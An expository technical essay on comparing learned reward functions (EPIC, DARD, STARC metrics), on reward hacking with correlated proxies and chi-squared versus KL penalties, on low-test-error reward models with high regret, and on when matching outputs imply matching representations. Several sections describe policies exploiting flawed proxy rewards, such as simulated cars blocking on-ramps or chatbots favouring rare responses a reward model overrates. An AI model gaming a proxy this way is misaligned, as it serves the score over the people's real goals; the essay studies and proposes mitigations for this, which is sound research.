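For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. Nobody has a formula for a good response, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually assume that people prefer the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards of the first and second responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

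One way to compare two reward functions is to train a policy on each and see what the policies do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can make a good reward function look bad because the training went wrong, or make a bad one look good. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent will correctly go to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's worst option.

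### Why different rewards can have the same best policy

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every policy's return by 10, so the best policy stays the best. Less obviously, potential shaping also preserves the best policy. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching a door. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the door, shaping also rewards the robot for each step toward the door and penalizes it for most steps away.

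Over a whole run, nearly all of these extra payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The remaining term depends only on where the robot starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other additive change will alter the best policies for some reward function in some environment. (Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping.)

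Two reward functions can look very different, and even be nearly uncorrelated, while making the same behaviour optimal. We therefore want a distance between reward functions that ignores scaling and shaping, much as we wanted a similarity score that ignores the order of the neurons.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares reward functions without training a policy. It has three steps.

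1. Remove the shaping from each reward function. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions, draw $S$ and $S'$ independently from the first and $A$ from the second, and compute the canonical form
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$
2. Draw transitions from a coverage distribution, the reference distribution over states, actions and next states, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards.
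3. Convert the correlation into the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The first step works because it cancels any shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ added to $R$. The first term in the expectation gains $\gamma^2\mathbb{E}[\Phi]-\gamma\Phi(s')$, the second gains $\Phi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi]$, and the third gains $\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi]-\gamma^2\mathbb{E}[\Phi]$. These sum to $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the shaping exactly, whichever distributions we chose. Correlation then removes any difference in scale.

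The choice of inputs still matters for rewards that are not equivalent. If neither the coverage distribution nor the distribution over states includes a state, the reward there has no effect on the distance.

Gleave and colleagues proved a bound that makes this dependence explicit. Regret is how much return we lose under $R_A$ by using the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$. Let $K$ be a number such that neither of these policies, at any time step, makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. Then

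$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

If a transition has probability 1 in 10,000 in the coverage distribution and one of the best policies makes that transition half the time, $K$ is at least 5,000. If the coverage distribution is uniform, we know only that $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor $16K/(1-\gamma)$ could then be as large as 1.3 million, so the bound would be informative only for very small distances. $K$ is smaller when the coverage distribution resembles the transitions the best policies make, but we usually don't know those policies before training.

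### The PointMaze test

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned ones. The first came from regression on the true rewards, the second from preferences between runs, and the other two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. They also wrote a fifth reward by hand, called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one state on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal.

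The coverage distribution came from an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two. The last column gives the true return of policies trained from scratch on each reward. Policies trained on the true reward got −5.2.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
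| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and each distance changes by less than a factor of two. EPIC varied less with coverage than the distance based on the correlation between the total rewards of whole runs. By that correlation-based distance, the state-only AIRL reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was under random coverage, but only 1.5 times as far under expert coverage.

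Mirage is the exception. Under random and expert coverage, it appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, but policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.9994 under random coverage and 0.68 under the mixture. The error shows up under the mixture because the expert gets around the wall and random actions then lead away from the goal, sometimes to the mirage.

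This supports Gleave and colleagues' advice to choose a distribution that broadly covers plausible transitions. However, they had placed the mirage themselves, so they could check that the mixture reached it. They would not have noticed a similar error in a corner that neither policy visits.

The AIRL rewards had a related problem. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and these policies got true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, nearly as good as any others. But policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made, but not on those a new policy tries while learning.

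### Should impossible transitions count?

EPIC's first step draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues wanted this because a transition that is impossible in training might become possible in deployment. In one of their examples, two reward functions have the same best path past a cliff if the agent always moves where it intends, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best path under one of them is farther from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, even though their best policies are identical when the agent never slips.

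For learned rewards, this is a problem. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward model's output for a teleporting robot is likely to be arbitrary, because its training data contain nothing similar. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. Its canonical form is

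$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ one it could reach from $s'$. The last term can still involve impossible transitions, since $S''$ need not be reachable from $S'$, but the two states are usually close together. DARD then computes the Pearson distance over a coverage distribution, as EPIC does.

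Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to avoid moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These are the distances from the true reward with coverage from random actions:

| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
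| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, the preference reward is closer to the true reward than the regression reward is under EPIC, even though the preference reward led to a much worse policy. DARD orders the two correctly, but only by a small margin. In Bouncing Balls, the regression model's EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014 when Wulfe and colleagues trained it on randomly paired states, the kind of transition EPIC uses. This is strong evidence that the impossible transitions caused the large distance, but weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the network's inputs to make it likely.

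Noise in the reward model can dominate a DARD comparison when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where EPIC had worked well. DARD also assumes the environment will behave the same way after deployment. If it might not, the large EPIC distance could be a useful warning, since we don't know what the learned reward would encourage under the new conditions.

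### What STARC guarantees

The EPIC distance can also be small between reward functions that rank policies in opposite order. Suppose two reward functions give the same huge rewards to impossible transitions, and small rewards of opposite sign to possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the huge rewards dominate the correlation and the distance is close to 0, even though the two functions rank every pair of policies in opposite order. The regret bound still holds because $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is also huge, which makes the bound larger than any regret possible in the environment.

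Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst returns available. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's returns under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose we switch from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ rates at least as highly. The worst case is

$$W = \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2:\;J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)}\;\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}.$$

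They define a family of distances $d$, the STARC metrics, and prove that for each one there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\le W\le U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards (leaving aside rewards under which every policy is equally good). A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large distance guarantees that some switch would be costly. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC provides neither bound on $W$.

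To compute a STARC metric, we first remove shaping and one further difference that has no effect on behavior. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent to 5 for both. One canonical form that removes both is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state that action $a$ actually leads to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. We then divide each result by its size and measure the distance between them.

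The guarantee covers all policies in one environment, so we would need to recompute the distance if the environment changed. The definition of size also still depends on a reference distribution. The Euclidean norm weights every transition equally, but we could weight transitions by a coverage distribution instead. In a finite environment the guarantee holds for any positive weights, but $U$ can become very large if an important transition has a tiny weight.

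Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same norm. Changing the norms mattered at least as much as switching between these three distances. One change raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while another lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

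These distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because sampling noise only adds to the distance. The estimates still put the other rewards in the expected order, from 1.26 for a similar reward to 1.71 for the exact opposite.

### Correlation before and after training

Suppose a chatbot's ordinary responses are good or bad with equal probability. The true reward and a learned proxy both give +1 to the good ones and −1 to the bad ones. There is also a strange response that the chatbot gives once in 10,000 times, for which the true reward is −10 and the proxy's is +10. If the strange response makes up a share $p$ of all responses, the correlation between the two rewards is

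$$\rho = \frac{1-100p}{1+100p}.$$

The correlation is 0.98 when 0.01% of responses are strange ($p = 0.0001$), 0 when 1% are, and −0.96 when half are. At $p = 0.0001$, a test on 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of including no strange responses, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1.

Training on the proxy makes the strange response more common. A simple form of optimization is to generate $n$ responses and keep the one that the proxy scores highest:

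| Responses generated | Chance of keeping the strange one | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.69 | −5.95 |

A proxy reward that works well for choosing among ten responses can fail badly at choosing among ten thousand. If the proxy correlates with the true reward on ordinary behavior, that is reasonable evidence that it will work under light optimization, but we can't rely on that correlation under stronger optimization.

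*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this breakdown. The definition uses a base policy, such as the chatbot before RLHF. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that nobody would have reason to choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

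Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with short commutes under normal driving. When they trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere.

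### How far can a policy move from the base?

If the correlation holds only for the base policy's behavior, we can try to keep the new policy close to it. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends on each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference from the base policy by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

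Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. They proved that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

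RLHF usually penalizes a different quantity, the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes. In the chatbot example, the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.69 for always giving a good ordinary response and 9.2 for always giving the strange response. The $\chi^2$ divergences are 1 and 9,999. With the recommended $\lambda$, the best policy under the $\chi^2$ penalty gives the strange response 0.5% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.94. With a KL penalty of any strength, the average true reward is at most 0.34, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy avoid bad ordinary responses also lets it give the strange response too often.

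Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in several environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. (The last row uses a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.)

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
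| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented this, and in insulin dosing it recovered most of the possible improvement. Part of its advantage comes from penalizing changes in which states occur. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, the difference between the penalties is within the variation between runs. All these results use the best penalty strength, chosen by looking at the true reward, which we couldn't do in practice.

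Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst case instead. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy, and look for the policy whose lowest true reward across all of them is as high as possible. They solved the inner problem exactly, which gives

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

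The new term under the square root recognizes that some of the movement away from the base policy is just what improving the proxy requires. Here is how the two bounds compare in the chatbot example:

| Policy | Actual $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a good ordinary response | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Always the strange response | −9.95 | −10.05 | −9.95 |

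For the strange response the new bound is exact, because the true reward in this example is the worst one compatible with the correlation.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method across five environments. They left out runs that reached states and actions the base policy never visits, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be there. They reported the frequency of such runs separately. The earlier method still produced some, partly because the network that estimates $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$ had received too little training. Liu and colleagues also had no principled way to choose $r$, which their method requires, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

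Both approaches leave the proxy unchanged. In the chatbot example, correcting one response would be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) pursue this idea in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They ask people to compare the optimized policy's behavior with a reference policy's, then correct the proxy mainly where it scored bad behavior too highly.

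### Low test error and high regret

A reward model's test error is also an average over a reference distribution. In the chatbot example, the proxy's average error is $20 \times 0.0001 = 0.002$, or about 0.02% of the true reward's range. But the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the strange response, the worst one available.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They define a data distribution $D$ as safe if every reward model $\hat R$ with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$. Error is measured as a share of the true reward's range, and regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

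Their first result is positive. If $D$ gives every combination of state and action some probability, it is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. It suffices that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}{\max R-\min R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

The condition is hard to meet because of the factor $\min D(s,a)$, the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 and we want regret below 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.000007. A chatbot has far more than 10,000 possible responses, so the error would have to be much smaller. The condition could be relaxed by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$.

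The second result starts from a fixed error. If some policy has regret of at least $L$, and everything it does has a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data, then $D$ is unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that gives this policy's behavior a very high reward and is correct everywhere else. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers rarely occur in training data, so a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its test error.

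Collecting different data doesn't always help. Suppose a test allows an average error of 1%, and there are 200 styles of harmful answer with no answers in common. Whatever data distribution we use, at least one style makes up at most 0.5% of the data, so a reward model can be wrong about that style and still pass.

Fluri and colleagues proved a similar result for training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For any fixed penalty strength, some data distributions still permit high regret. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, because their penalty strength, $\lambda$, depends on the proxy. A proxy that gives an enormous reward to a rare response has a larger standard deviation and usually a lower correlation with the true reward, and both increase $\lambda$.

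These results show that a bad reward model can have low test error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Networks often generalize better than the worst case, and a reward model that has learned to reject harmful answers in ten styles may also reject them in an eleventh. I take the theorem to mean that low test error doesn't guarantee a good reward model, not that RLHF will fail.

### Scoring every possible response

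If the responses are short enough, we can test all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten public reward models to score every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 256,000 such answers for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. The paper compares the models' rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of answers in the same order, 0 if they do so for half of the pairs and −1 if they do so for none.

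All pairs of reward models were positively correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied considerably. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while the other ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" there. Models tended to be more alike when they shared a base model or had similar positions on a public leaderboard. Together, these two factors explained 80% of the variation in the correlations.

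Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using more than 7,000 things and ideas that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between pairs. The average $\tau$ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the human ranking it was only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. This lower agreement with people is a reason for caution about Gleave and colleagues' suggestion that larger clusters of learned rewards are more likely to be correct, since reward models may share the same mistakes. For example, "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the average model ranking. But the website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question from the models.

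Testing every answer removes sampling error, but it still involves choosing a reference distribution. Like Park and colleagues' inner product, it counts each token once, so most pairs involve answers that no sensible policy would give. Suppose two reward models rank 128,000 tokens identically, except that the first model puts one token at the top and the second puts it at the bottom. Their $\tau$ is 0.99997, but a policy trained on the first model could learn to give the answer that the second rates worst.

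The set is also exhaustive only for one-token answers to one question. The highest single-token score from one of the Gemma-based models was 4.56, but Christian and colleagues found a three-token answer to the same question that scored 9.45.

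## If two models give the same outputs, must their representations match?

If two language models give exactly the same outputs, their last-layer representations must match up to a linear map, as long as the inputs and outputs are varied enough. Nearly equal outputs may not guarantee such a match, depending on how we measure the difference between the outputs.

A language model gives token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is its vector for the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is its vector for the token. Many image classifiers work the same way, with one vector per class. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two such models use $m$-dimensional vectors and always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's text vectors into the other's. Such maps don't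 affect CCA scores, so the pair would score 1.

### Why equal probabilities determine the last layer

The proof compares each token $y$ with a fixed token $y_0$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities gives

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0)\big).$$

If models A and B give the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both. Choose $m$ tokens and put their differences $\gamma(y)-\gamma(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix, $L_A$ for model A and $L_B$ for model B. Then $L_A^\top\lambda_A(x) = L_B^\top\lambda_B(x)$, so

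$$\lambda_A(x) = (L_A^\top)^{-1}L_B^\top\,\lambda_B(x).$$

The matrix in front of $\lambda_B(x)$ is the same for every text. For this to be an invertible linear map, model A has to meet two diversity conditions:

- Its token differences must span all $m$ dimensions, so that $L_A$ has an inverse. This takes at least $m+1$ possible outputs.
- Its text vectors must also span all $m$ dimensions, or the map might not be invertible.

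GPT-2 easily has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens for vectors of roughly a thousand entries, but a classifier with 10 classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer has too few.

The second condition depends on the reference set. If we take one vector from each of 200 prompts, the vectors span at most 200 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 in many language models. Taking a vector at every token position gives us more vectors, but they may still not span every direction if the prompts are all of one kind.

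For example, suppose the text vectors of models A and B are $(a, b)$ and $(a, c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are again positivity, formality and length. B's token vectors ignore length, and both models use positivity in the same way. On texts with $b = 0$, the two models give identical probabilities, but B's vectors vary with length and A's don't, so no linear map turns A's vectors into B's. Their outputs differ only once we include texts of varying formality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that models that match on a task can still differ in which irrelevant information they discard.

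*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows what remains true without the diversity conditions. Only the projection of each text vector onto a certain subspace affects the probabilities. If two models give the same probabilities, their subspaces have the same dimension and an invertible linear map connects the projections. The rest of each vector is unconstrained. This result also covers models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

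All these results assume that the two models give the same output probabilities for every input the results cover. Testing can't establish this for all possible texts, although a proof from the weights sometimes can.

### Earlier layers

The theorem applies only to the last layer. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared each pair of models by SVCCA. The last layers were much more correlated than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models have different widths and different outputs.

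Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the guarantee to earlier layers, provided that the part of the network between the layer and the output roughly preserves distances, at least locally. If that part stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of $1+L$, two models with the same outputs have the same representations up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The square root is 0 when distances don't change, but already 0.46 at $L = 0.1$. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

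Robustness to noise in the weights can also constrain a network's hidden layers. In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, it forced the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task. Low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs still allowed arbitrary representations in these networks.

### A small KL divergence is not enough

Separately trained models almost never give exactly equal probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

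$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p_A(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)},$$

which is 0 only if the probabilities are equal on the reference distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have a KL divergence as small as we like while no linear map relates their last-layer vectors.

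In a small version of their construction, a classifier has four classes and two-dimensional vectors. In model A, the class vectors for cat, dog, car and ship point north, east, south and west, and all have length $\rho$. Each image's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as its class vector. Model B is the same except that dog and car swap directions, for both the class vectors and the image vectors.

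In model A, the vectors for cats and cars point in opposite directions, and any linear map keeps them opposite. In model B, the two vectors are at right angles, so no linear map turns A's vectors into B's.

For a picture of a cat, both models rank "cat" first. Model A considers "car" the least likely answer and model B considers "dog" the least likely. As $\rho$ grows, all the wrong answers become so unlikely that this difference hardly affects the KL divergence. If the four classes are equally common, we get:

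| $\rho$ | Probability of the right class | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The image vectors don't change from row to row, so neither does CCA. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above about 0.001. Training to a lower loss doesn't rule out such dissimilar representations, since both models can predict the labels almost perfectly.

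They looked for the same effect in real classifiers by training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 several times with two-dimensional representations. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55.

This shows that training can rearrange classes, but the KL divergence here was about 1.1, so it doesn't show that this happens when the divergence is small. Two dimensions also make rearrangement unusually easy to detect, since ten classes have to fit around a circle. In nine dimensions, ten classes can all be the same distance apart, and then swapping two of them is a reflection, which CCA ignores.

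Another of their experiments suggests that larger networks may partly avoid the problem. They trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons, to classify points in a plane. Wider networks had more similar output distributions and representations.

### Why logits work better

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, here $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we first subtract the average over all tokens. Let $u_A(x)$ and $u_B(x)$ be the resulting lists of logits. In February 2026, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, defined the logit distance by

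$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u_A(x)-u_B(x)\rVert^2$$

and proved that

$$\text{mean CCA} \ge 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

The logits come from vectors of length $m$, so they vary in at most $m$ directions, and $\mu_m$ is the variance of model A's logits in the direction where they vary least. In the four-class example, $d_{\text{logit}}^2 = 2\rho^2$ and $\mu_m = \rho^2$, so the bound is 0 for every $\rho$. A bound of 0 is consistent with the actual value of 0.5 and, unlike a shrinking KL divergence, doesn't suggest that the models are becoming more alike.

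The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each token's difference in log-probability by the token's probability. Suppose a token has probability one in a million in model A and one in a billion in model B. Its log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence. The proof of the exact theorem uses the log-odds of $m+1$ tokens to work out where a text vector lies. In a language model, $m$ may be several thousand, and only a few tokens are plausible at most points in a text, so most of these log-odds involve unlikely tokens.

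KL does give a guarantee if no probability in either model is below some floor $\tau$ (less than 1/3). In that case,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000. At that value, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million, so guaranteeing a logit distance below 1 requires a KL divergence below about 0.00000004. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the requirement stricter.

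The logit bound also depends on the reference distribution, through both the average over $x$ and $\mu_m$. With $m = 50$ and $d_{\text{logit}}^2 = 1$, mean CCA is at least 0.8 if $\mu_m = 0.1$, but if $\mu_m = 0.01$ the bound is negative and therefore useless. A narrow set of prompts can cause this by leaving the logits nearly constant in one direction.

Counting every token equally has a drawback too. A model's ranking of very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, in which case a large logit distance need not matter. Nielsen and colleagues recommend logits when the structure of the representation matters, for example when we want to preserve interpretable concepts.

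### Copying a teacher's outputs

They tested this with distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. They trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimize the squared logit distance. One dataset, SUB, contains generated pictures of birds, each labeled with a species and an attribute such as crest color. The teacher learned both, and a linear classifier could predict the attribute from its last layer with 92% accuracy.

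| Dataset | Student minimizes | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic points | Logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 0.49 | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the KL students were slightly better at naming the species, but their last layer had lost nearly all linearly readable information about the attribute. When the attribute was read from a variant that minimized the absolute difference in logits, the score was 0.75, compared with 0.03 for guessing. Testing only the species labels would not have revealed that the KL students had lost this information.

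On the synthetic data and SUB, however, the logit students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did. Part of their advantage may therefore come from easier training rather than from what the two measures can detect. The experiments didn't include language models.

In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) damaged a language model and then tried to repair it by training it to match the original's output distribution. This brought its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to within about 1% of the original's. The two models ranked the same next token highest 98% of the time, but their internal representations were no better aligned than before the repair.

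Matching the representations instead raised CKA to about 0.99 in each layer, but left perplexity 100 to 10,000 times worse. CKA ignores rotations, so a layer can have nearly perfect CKA with the original and still produce outputs that the next layer's weights can't use.

### What a tester can learn from sampled text

A tester who can only send prompts and read replies has less information than any of these results assume. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed-model APIs don't expose logits. Sampled text shows the selected tokens but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

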